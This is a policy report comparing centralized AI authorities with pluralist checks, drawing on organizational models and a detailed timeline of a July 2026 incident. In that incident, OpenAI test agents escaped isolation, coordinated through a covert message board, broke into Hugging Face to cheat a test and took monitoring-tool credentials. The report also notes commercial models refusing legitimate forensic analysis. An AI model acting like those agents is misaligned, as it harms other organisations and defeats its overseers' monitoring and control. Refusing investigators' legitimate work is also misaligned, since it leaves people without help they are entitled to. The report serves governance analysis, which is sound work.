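# Whether centralized AI authorities would respond faster than pluralist checks

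## The case for central authority when AI advances fast

In most democracies, no single body controls the development of advanced AI. Private companies build the leading systems, agencies oversee parts of their business, courts hear disputes, and outside researchers and rival firms look for faults. Some people who expect AI to advance very quickly think this arrangement is too slow for an emergency and propose putting one body, usually a national government, in charge. Their proposal rests largely on the claim that a central authority would respond to a dangerous AI system sooner than scattered institutions could. This claim can be at least partly checked, because pandemics, bank runs, software failures and wars have tested both kinds of arrangement.

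A *centralized authority* here means one body that can order others to act or stop without their consent. *Pluralist checks* are several independent bodies (agencies, courts, firms, researchers, other states) that can each observe, object or act. Real governments mix the two, and a central body may lack the power to give orders, in which case it has to persuade others to act. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that in October 2026 President Donald Trump put Clayton in charge of a new AI task force. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI, but Trump had not said what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

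### Fast takeoff

"Takeoff" means the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far beyond them. In a *fast takeoff*, capability rises so quickly that the dangerous stage lasts days to months rather than years. Earlier writers had even shorter periods in mind. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "minutes, hours, or days" and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "weeks or less".

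The usual mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the research faster still. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, examines whether this loop would speed up or fade. Much depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, progress fades because the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the automated workforce. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. Estimates from past AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If it stays in that range after full automation, with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A six-month rulemaking at that point would span five years of progress at today's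 pace.

That estimate is conditional, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed. Shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs of three months or more could all slow the loop. Luuk adds that an AI system that needs new physical knowledge has to wait for experiments, however clever it is. In Luuk's simulation, an agent that always picked the best available experiment took about 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster. The fastest dangers are therefore most likely in purely digital fields such as hacking, where a failed attempt wastes almost no time or money.

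Speed matters for oversight because most institutions assume they can learn from one problem before the next arrives. A regulator, for example, investigates, proposes a rule, hears objections and amends it. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking. They add that people will lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems as they drop out of AI research.

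### The argument, step by step

With those pieces in place, the argument for central authority runs roughly as follows.

1. AI capability may rise so fast that a danger appears and becomes irreversible within weeks.
2. Independent bodies need time to notice the danger, argue about it and agree on a response.
3. A unified command needs less time, because one office can settle the question and order everyone else to comply.
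4. Nobody can build such a command during the emergency, since passing laws and reorganizing agencies would take longer than the danger allows.
5. Governments should therefore concentrate authority over advanced AI beforehand.

The best-known version of this argument is Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, published in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicts a government-led project, modeled loosely on wartime precedents, by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly, but that an intelligence explosion will be "more like fighting a war". He imagines officials deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months because safety readings are ambiguous, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He wants a chain of command to make that decision, not the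 head of a startup.

Others want emergency powers without a national project. The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026), a column by a university student, calls for legal authority to shut down a dangerous system the moment a crisis begins, "not after weeks of congressional debate". In a British parliamentary debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel complained that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre" and proposed a last-resort power for ministers. A US bill described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action.

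Step 2 is weaker than it looks because it applies only to *required consent*, where several bodies must all agree before anyone acts. Many pluralist systems instead give each body *independent power to act*. A cloud provider can cut off a customer, and a researcher can publish a warning, without waiting for a regulator or a court. Adding bodies slows down a system that requires consent, but it may well speed up one with independent powers, since only one body has to notice the problem and act.

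There is also a gap between steps 4 and 5. If setting up powers takes too long in a crisis, that is a reason to set them up early, but not to give them all to one body. *Pre-delegated authority* is power with stated triggers that needs no new permission during the crisis, and a legislature could grant it to three agencies as easily as to one.

This gap explains why many people who take fast takeoff seriously do not reach step 5. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI without knowing when, and so recommends acting early. But Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate a US national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and authoritarian lock-in, even though they grant it a "centralized ability to implement safeguards". They prefer an internationally agreed "off switch", built before anyone needs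 it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the *AI 2027* scenario, expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a few years. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he nonetheless argues for a verified slowdown between the United States and China, with AI spread widely.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement does not specify who would control those tools. IFP, a Washington think tank, also supports preparation, but one of its criteria is that policymakers should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

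### Faster at what?

Saying that a central authority would respond faster means that it would notice a danger sooner, decide what to do sooner, and carry out the decision sooner. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, an army may execute orders within minutes even if it was the last to learn of the danger.

It helps to divide *response time*, the time from the start of a hazard to its containment, into five stages.

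| Stage | What happens | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The hazard exists, but nobody has recognized it | Someone recognizes it |
| Escalation | The warning travels from the person who sees the hazard to a person who can act on it | That person has the warning |
| Decision | Those with power to act weigh the warning and their options | They choose a course |
| Execution | People or machines carry out the choice | The measure takes effect |
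| Recovery | Responders deal with what remains of the hazard, repair damage and undo measures that failed or went too far | The hazard no longer spreads and the affected systems run safely again |

Response time is the sum of the five, which limits what any one improvement can achieve. If the decision takes a tenth of the total, even an instant decision shortens the response by only a tenth.

The case for a central authority is strongest when a decision has to be made, because one office can end an argument that several equals might continue for weeks. Even then, the office may add approval steps of its own. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a government-run effort, includes two sensible precautions that take time: a board that approves red lines on what AI systems may do, and oversight that grows as AI speeds up the research.

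How early a government detects a problem with an AI system depends more on its access to AI companies than on how much authority it has. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest systems internally first, so the earliest signs of trouble will probably appear inside a private company. A government with sweeping powers but no access to that company would not notice them sooner than anyone else. It could demand reports or place inspectors there, but so could an ordinary regulator.

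The argument for central authority tends to leave out escalation, the stage when a warning reaches someone who can act on it. Escalation takes almost no time when the person who spots the hazard can also stop it. Under a central authority, every warning has to pass through the offices between them. A central authority may regain the advantage at the execution stage, because a single order can bind firms that would otherwise wait for their competitors to stop first. But there must be a working way to carry out the order, and Sobel's complaint was that Britain lacks one.

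Some delays also slow the hazard itself. Luuk's simulation included ten points at which an agent had to wait for authorization. In a digital setting, a superintelligent agent reached its final level of capability 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one without these waits, but only 2.8 times as fast with them. The model is stylized, but it shows why removing slow approvals is poor general advice. Requiring an AI system to get approval before it acts gives everyone else more time, and the harmful approvals are those that responders must get after something has gone wrong.

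### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines whether to centralize the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Centralizing here means merging the existing Western projects or shutting down all but the leader. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that this would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain and call the overall question very unclear.

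They find that centralizing could either speed up or slow down development. A single project could pool the West's computing power, which should accelerate its work. But more bureaucracy and less innovation once competition ends could slow it, and China might try to slow it too, for example by blockading Taiwan. China might also centralize in response and keep pace.

This argument is about how fast AI is built, which is different from how fast an authority can respond to its dangers. The two partly conflict, because a project that builds faster also reaches the dangerous stage sooner. Forethought replies on behalf of centralizers that a bigger lead over China would leave room to pause at the critical moment. But it also notes that a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to stop, even if it had the power to.

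The effect on security is also mixed. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would attract heavier attacks, possibly earlier. Davidson and Hadshar also do not accept that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs might reduce the number of projects without reducing it to one, and a government can be deeply involved through defense contracts.

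Readers who replied to the note raised several objections. One compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn that contains some catastrophic outcomes, so more projects mean more chances of catastrophe. Another doubted that several projects could ever be as secure as one, since overall security would depend on the least secure project. A third thought the note relied on a low probability of AI takeover, because worrying about people gaining too much power presumes that people stay in control. This last objection has some merit, since Forethought put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10% and admitted that it had not modeled the trade-off.

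Readers disagreed most sharply about speed. One argued that centralization would slow AI progress massively, and cited nuclear fusion, where many groups learned quickly in the 1960s until funding converged on one design and progress stalled. Another answered that fusion had lacked the necessary magnets and materials, so centralization was more likely a result of the difficulty than its cause. The history fits both accounts, a recurring problem with such examples. A more useful reply was that pooled computing power does not guarantee speed, because two teams with identical machines can progress at very different rates depending on how well they are managed.

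### The leader as a single point of failure

Even if a central authority is quicker and a wise person runs it, that person can still fall ill, misread the evidence or lose the post in a power struggle, and the importance of the post makes such a struggle more likely. One person is also easier to threaten or bribe than a whole profession. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) favors some central functions on the grounds that distributed systems handle systemic shocks poorly, but it accepts that too much centralization creates "brittle single points of failure".

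A central authority might respond quickly in most crises but very slowly in the few where its leader is wrong, because nobody else is allowed to act in the leader's place. Its average response time would hide these delays. If the worst outcomes are irreversible, the slowest responses matter far more than the typical one.

Aschenbrenner gives a partial answer in *Situational Awareness*. He points out that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders already restrain the government's control of nuclear weapons, and he trusts them more than the improvised boards of AI companies. He also concedes that the government will probably be late and clumsy, and may not prove competent. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, rejects the bargain altogether. In *All Watched Over*, he argues that "no one entity should be in charge" and recalls how governments have used real threats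 to take away freedoms, an objection that no finding about response times would answer.

### What would count as evidence

Evidence that central authorities respond faster would include cases where several bodies had the same warning, lost days because they had to agree, and did worse than a comparable body under one command. Evidence against this would include cases where most of the delay came before the warning reached anyone with power, where an outsider acted before the center did, or where the center had both the warning and the power to act but waited. A fair count must also include *false halts*, stops ordered when there was no real danger, because an authority that shuts everything down at the first alarm responds quickly but may do a great deal of harm.

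Past crises are imperfect evidence for AI even when the records are good. Countries and firms that centralize differ in wealth, skill and luck from those that do not, and these differences may fully explain a faster response. An AI system might also try to deceive the people investigating it, which viruses and faulty software do not do. AI may also change how quickly institutions can respond. LawAI suggests that AI could apply a president's preferences to decisions throughout the executive branch, which would remove some of the delay long found in large hierarchies. The same tools could help a small agency or an outside researcher spot trouble sooner.

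Chan and colleagues argue that courts, rival firms and other states restrain one another only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. That condition held in every historical case, and the possibility that AI could end it is the hardest difference to allow for when drawing on those cases.

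## How hierarchies and networks create or cut delay

A group of bodies responds as fast as its quickest member when each can act alone, but only as fast as its slowest when all must consent.

### First to act, last to agree

Suppose five bodies learn of a hazard on the same day and any one of them could contain it. Each takes 10 days on average to act. Their delays are independent, so one body's delay doesn't predict another's. The delays also follow an exponential distribution, which means that a body that has not yet acted has roughly a one in ten chance of acting the next day, however long it has waited.

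A lone authority of this kind takes 10 days on average. If any of the five can act alone, the first does so after an average of 2 days, because there are five chances each day instead of one. If all five must agree, the first agrees after an average of 2 days, the second takes another 2.5, and the remaining three add 3.3, 5 and 10, for a total of about 22.8 days.

If the hazard doubles every 2 days, as a computer worm or an infection might, it grows about 2-fold in 2 days, 32-fold in 10 and 2,700-fold in 22.8. Required consent takes about 11 times as long as independent action here, so responders face a hazard more than 1,000 times as large.

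Occasional long delays matter even more than these averages suggest. The chance that the lone authority has not acted after 20 days, when the hazard has grown about 1,000-fold, is 13.5%. The chance that none of the five independent bodies has acted by then is about 1 in 22,000. If the hazard could grow forever, its expected size when the lone authority acted would be infinite, because very long delays, though rare, would let it grow so large. With five independent bodies, the expected size would be only about 3.3 times the starting size.

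The advantage shrinks quickly if the delays are not independent, as when every body waits for the same warning. Suppose that 8 of the 10 days pass before anyone hears of the hazard, and only the remaining 2 vary from one body to another. The first of the five then acts after 8.4 days on average, only 1.6 days before the lone authority, and all five agree after about 12.6 days.

The calculation also assumes that one body can contain the whole hazard. That may be true if a single cloud provider runs all the machines a dangerous AI system is using, but it is false if five companies each run a copy and all of them have to stop. The hazard then lasts until the slowest company acts, after 22.8 days on average, while a central authority that could bind all five would need only 10. The speed argument for central power is most convincing in this situation.

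### The price of quick action

Letting decision makers act independently also makes it easier to act by mistake. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of organizing people who sometimes misjudge projects. In a *polyarchy*, a project goes ahead if any one decision maker approves it, while in a *hierarchy*, every level must approve it. A polyarchy therefore accepts more projects than a hierarchy, both good and bad.

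An emergency stop can be treated as the project. If each of two officials would order a stop in 80% of real dangers and 20% of false alarms, letting either act alone means they miss 4% of real dangers and order a stop in 36% of false alarms. If both must agree, they miss 36% of real dangers and order a stop in 4% of false alarms. The better rule depends on how often alarms are real and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one alarm in ten is real, letting either official act alone is better whenever missing a danger does more than nine times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. If one in 10,000 is real, missing a danger has to do about 10,000 times as much harm.

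The risk of a false halt is higher with five bodies than with one. Suppose each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly ordering a stop when something odd but harmless happens. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With ten such events a year, a lone authority would cause a false halt every two years on average, and five bodies would cause more than two a year.

There are also rules between these extremes. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) looked for the best committee size and level of consensus, weighing both kinds of error against the cost of more evaluation. Applying the same idea to the five bodies gives the following results.

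| Who can order a halt | Average delay (days) | Growth of hazard over that delay | Chance of a false halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | 10 | 32-fold | 5% |
| Any one of five | 2 | 2-fold | 23% |
| Any two of five | 4.5 | 5-fold | 2.3% |
| Any three of five | 7.8 | 15-fold | 0.1% |
| All five | 22.8 | 2,700-fold | 1 in 3 million |

Letting any two of the five order a halt is faster than relying on the lone authority and less prone to false alarms. Even requiring a simple majority does better on both counts. However, the table leaves out the time the bodies need to contact each other and count votes, which could easily erase an advantage of a few days. A rule that let two signatures trigger a halt automatically would avoid most of this delay.

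The table also assumes that the bodies make mistakes independently. Agencies that buy the same monitoring software, or read the same mistaken report, tend to be wrong together. If half of each body's 5% error rate came from a shared source, the chance of a false halt by any one of the five would fall from 23% to about 14%, because some of their mistakes would coincide. But if a halt required all five to agree, the chance of a false one would rise from 1 in 3 million to 1 in 40, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence that the halt was justified.

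Adding more decision-making bodies cannot cheaply eliminate errors. *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (Sah 1991) discusses the Moore–Shannon theorem, an engineering result that shows how to build a completely reliable system from unreliable parts. The result requires infinitely many parts, which for an economist means an infinite cost.

A lone authority's error rate is unlikely to stay at 5% either. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) modeled how managers choose other managers. They found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralized system, because one person's judgment affects so many appointments. If a government centralizes under excellent leadership, the same office may therefore perform much worse some years later.

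### Well-meaning people who act too soon

The risk of false halts is an example of the *unilateralist's curse*, a broader problem described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Suppose any one of N people can take an action that affects everyone, and each will take it if it seems good on balance. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability p of misjudging it, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This approaches 1 as N grows, even if everyone is careful and unselfish.

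In their model, each person's estimate equals the action's true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and a typical error has size 1, a single person acts wrongly about 16% of the time, and at least one person in a group of four does so about half the time. A historical example is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many settlers could have released them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting little harm.

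Requiring every member's consent produces the same curse in reverse. When any member can block an action, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides, so the group rejects too many good proposals. Bostrom and colleagues cite UN Security Council vetoes as an example, though some of these reflect national interests rather than honest mistakes. If five careful agencies could each veto an emergency stop, they would let too many real dangers continue.

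One remedy is for each person to demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold for acting is an estimated value of 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, instead of zero. But a body that waits for stronger evidence acts later, so this remedy loses some of the speed that independent power provides.

Another remedy is to let one person decide for the group. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately arbitrary rule that only the tallest member may act. The rule works surprisingly well because the group no longer acts on its most optimistic estimate, but it exposes everyone to the tallest member's errors. A central authority has much the same advantage and weakness, although a government would presumably choose its head less arbitrarily. In their five-person simulation, a majority vote did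 better still and came close to what people who knew the true value would achieve, but the simulation did not account for the time voting takes.

The curse is most serious for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing the details of a software flaw or attacking another country's data center. Operators can often reverse a false halt, with some losses, by switching the system back on. It would therefore make sense to let many bodies pause a system but only a few take drastic steps against it.

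Another objection to telling people to conform is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than unsuccessful ones. They also accept that more conformity could make matters worse where institutions already discourage people from acting alone. Many large agencies seem to fit this description, since an official who raises a false alarm often risks more than one who stays silent.

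### How long a hierarchy takes to think

This report has so far taken each body's delay as given, but economists have also modeled where the delay comes from. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as processors of limited capacity. He measures an organization by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn incoming information into a decision.

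Suppose that 64 field reports arrive at once and a manager needs an hour to read one and add it to a running summary. A single manager takes 64 hours. Eight managers can read eight reports each in 8 hours and then merge their summaries in pairs, from eight to four to two to one, in another 3 hours, for a total of 11. With 32 managers it takes 7 hours, and hiring more does not help, because merging also takes time.

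A well-designed hierarchy can be fast because a central authority can divide the reading among many people. But it cannot decide instantly, however many people it employs. Radner's model also leaves out most of what goes wrong in practice. Its managers all want the same thing, summarize without error and never hold back bad news. A real warning may be one strange report out of 64, and it is likely to be lost when the reports are summarized.

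*The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) is more favorable to central control. In its model, people take time to absorb messages but get quicker by specializing in one kind. Efficient networks are centralized, and managers delegate only when they are overloaded. The model fits an organization handling a steady flow of familiar reports better than one facing a new kind of emergency, when nobody has had the chance to specialize and people at the top are most likely to be overloaded. AI tools could change the result by reading and sorting the reports.

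The answer also depends on how fast the outside world changes. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) finds that large organizations gain by sharing information and costs and by pooling different risks, but that the time they spend processing old information crowds out recent information. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (Van Zandt) finds that the best hierarchies for allocating resources become smaller and more decentralized internally as the environment changes more quickly.

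This counts against the argument that fast AI progress calls for a large unified command. In Van Zandt's model, the need for speed is a reason to move decisions downward. Economists have since compared this implication with how firms fared in sudden downturns. A defender of central authority could reply that dividing a budget among departments is a poor model of shutting down an AI system. A shutdown may need only a few facts and one order. If so, the extra information local offices hold has little value, and the speed of the order matters more.

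In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and is never all in one mind. For instance, an engineer may know that a certain server always behaves oddly after an update but not think to write it down. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make decisions because they can adapt to changes soonest.

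Hayek recognized that these people also need to know about conditions elsewhere. In a market, they get this information from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economize without having to learn why. The danger of an AI system has no such price. A company that keeps running one may keep the profit while other people bear most of the risk. Local decisions about AI hazards therefore need some substitute for prices, such as shared alerts and liability for harm, and Hayek's argument is weaker where these are missing.

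### Experiments with wheels and circles

Psychologists began testing some of these ideas in the laboratory in the late 1940s. Leavitt's MIT doctoral thesis, *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (1949), grew out of work by Alex Bavelas. Leavitt put 100 students into 20 groups of five. Each group sat around a partitioned table and passed written notes through slots. Each student had a card with five symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that all five cards shared.

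Leavitt blocked some of the slots to control who could write to whom. In the *wheel*, four students could write only to a fifth in the center. In the *circle*, each could write to two neighbors, and nobody was in charge. Other groups worked in a chain or a Y shape. Each group solved 15 problems.

In theory, the circle was as fast as any arrangement of five people, because it could finish in three rounds of messages if everyone wrote at once in the right order. In practice, circle groups never settled on a system, while wheel groups usually found one by the fourth or fifth problem. Each group's fastest correct solution averaged 32.0 seconds for the wheel and 50.4 for the circle. On the problems where they sent the fewest notes, wheel groups used 8 and circle groups nearly 20.

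Leavitt put little weight on the times. Writing and passing notes took up most of each trial, results varied widely, and a dropped note could hide any effect of the network. He thought the experiment had not really tested speed, although the difference in fastest solutions was statistically significant. He also tested only five groups for each pattern.

Circle groups made more mistakes than wheel groups, an average of 16.6 over the session against 9.8, but they corrected 61% of theirs. One wheel group got stuck in the early trials because its central student misunderstood the method, took the others' information for finished answers and sent it back out as such. The other four had nobody else to consult, so the confusion spread to the whole group.

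Marvin Shaw's 1964 review covered the experiments that followed. Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt (2023), in *Shared language in the team network-performance association*, summarize its main finding as centralized groups doing better on simple tasks, such as matching symbols, and decentralized groups doing better on complex ones, such as mathematical problems and discussions. A likely reason is that a complex problem overloads the person in the center. Even on simple tasks, several experiments found no difference between networks.

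In their own experiment, Reagans and colleagues gave 77 teams of five a harder version of Leavitt's puzzle, with abstract shapes that had no obvious names. Fully connected teams quickly developed a shared vocabulary, but often settled on bad labels. Three of the six shapes looked like a bunny, but once someone suggested the word, others tended to adopt it. Members at the edge of a wheel kept trying different names for longer, and their teams ended up with more useful ones.

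The most accurate teams had two central members who could talk to each other as well as to everyone else. Teams arranged in ordinary wheels came next, and fully connected teams were the least accurate, although Shaw's finding suggests they should do well on such an unfamiliar task. Reagans and colleagues measured accuracy, not speed, and 32 of the teams did not finish all 15 rounds. Still, their result is a reason to doubt that adding communication channels always helps.

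All these experiments assume that everyone starts at the same moment, wants the group to succeed and knows what the problem is. Because nobody has to notice the problem first, the experiments provide evidence about escalation and decision but not about detection.

### Systems that need both kinds of control

The experiments treat simple and complex problems separately, but a serious accident can be both complex and urgent. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his own theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow calls systems *complex* when small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If these systems also have little slack, so that one failure quickly causes the next, they are *tightly coupled*. Nuclear power plants are his standard example.

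Perrow argues that tight coupling requires central decisions, because events move quickly and only people at the top can see the whole system. But when a system is also complex, he argues, it needs local decisions, because only operators close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of small faults. He thinks organizing a system both ways at once is difficult and perhaps impossible. He also found that risky systems tended to err toward centralization, which managers and designers generally prefer.

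Carrying out the existing plan faster would not have helped in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Four failures happened together, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted. According to Perrow, all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

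Adding more independent bodies is not a sure remedy either, because they can interfere with each other. Perrow describes a government building in Binghamton, New York, that was contaminated with dioxins. The cause was simple, but the many organizations involved fought over who was responsible and who controlled the cleanup. Five bodies with independent power could cause similar trouble, for example if one shut down the computers that another needed to trace an intruder. The calculation with five independent delays does not account for this.

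Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow is too pessimistic. They agree that backup devices can cause accidents. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they say Perrow considers backups the only way to make such systems safer, when engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling.

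Other researchers had cited aircraft carriers and air traffic control as proof that organizations can run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the contact between them and kept aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake before planes collide.

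The equivalent for AI would be to limit how many machines a system can reach, or how quickly it can copy itself, before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. In the five-body example, if the hazard doubled every 10 days instead of every 2, it would only double before an average lone authority acted, and grow about fivefold before all five bodies agreed. The choice between central and pluralist control would still matter, but far less.

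## The OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Both companies later published timelines, in places accurate to the minute. The timelines show how long people took to notice a dangerous AI system, warn others and stop the system.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can find and exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It intended to keep the agents isolated from the open internet, but some got out and searched for the answers to the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the intrusion.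 Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold in a version with more safeguards, also took part.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded private code. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having administrative access across several groups of servers. Still, the damage was small, and the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test. The agents' goals probably limited the damage more than the speed of the response did, since by July 12 they had credentials that would have let them do far more.

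### Seven weeks of warnings

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the agents first used an internal software service to reach the internet on May 26. Agents in separate runs had also begun using that service as an improvised message board to leave notes for one another. An internal team noticed message board activity and some of the forbidden internet access around the same time, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

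A second warning came on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the software service both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. They did not have to wait for a court, a regulator or a rival company to agree, but they made the wrong call, perhaps because they expected a test that asks agents to hack to set off hacking alarms.

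Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of the service crashed it. While restoring it the next day, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. After discovering that agents had gained administrator control, they took the service offline and canceled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16, less than five and a half hours after responders opened the incident.

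The response was quick but dealt with only part of the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for it did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although other OpenAI staff had established that the board existed eight days earlier. The leaders treated the episode as a break-in to one service. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC.

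OpenAI has since acknowledged that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) similarly describes the case as a failure of monitoring and governance as well as of the barriers around the agents.

### Hugging Face detects the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, says the intrusion was detected "earlier this week". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, after the security team cut their network access. Detection and containment therefore probably both happened that Monday. By then, about 58 hours had passed since agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server.

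Most of those hours fell on a weekend. Several of Hugging Face's security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but the company had not connected those signs or treated them with enough urgency. An AI system that sorts security alerts eventually linked the signs. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face thus had the same problem as OpenAI, but its delays lasted days instead of weeks. The judgment it had to make was also easier, because a stranger running commands on its servers was plainly an emergency, whereas OpenAI's staff had to identify hacking that went beyond what they had asked for.

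Commercial AI models then hindered the investigation. Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions, but the first models it tried, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. The company finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, so the refusals cannot have delayed it very long. They affected the reconstruction of the attack, and nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that they delayed containment. But a company that depended entirely on those commercial models would have been stuck, because its suppliers' rules would have been a single point of failure.

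### OpenAI finds the source

Hugging Face published its disclosure three days after cutting the agents off. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, and it was still running them.

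At 12:03 UTC on July 19, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's research systems. Nobody connected it with Hugging Face at first. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained control of the machine their environment ran on. One of them solved its assigned test problem three minutes before the shutdown began.

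The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI on July 20. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and it contacted Hugging Face to have them canceled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder had stolen them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realized its role. Hugging Face also reported that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the culprit within a day of comparing it.

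OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. By July 23 it had reportedly shut down all work using the experimental model and its close relatives, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model itself. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Even with full control of its own machines, the company took ten days from the first alert to find every version.

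| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First internet access through the software service, May 26 | OpenAI begins stopping the test, July 19 | 54 days |
| Network-scanning alert, June 27 | OpenAI begins stopping the test, July 19 | 22 days |
| Renewed internet access, July 8 | OpenAI's alert, July 19 | 11.5 days |
| First theft of Hugging Face secrets, July 11 | Agents' last action there, July 13 | 58 hours |
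| Agents' last action at Hugging Face, July 13 | Public disclosure, July 16 | 3 days |
| OpenAI's alert, July 19 | OpenAI begins stopping the test, July 19 | 5.6 hours |
| OpenAI begins stopping the test, July 19 | End of all training and use of the model, July 25 | 6 days |

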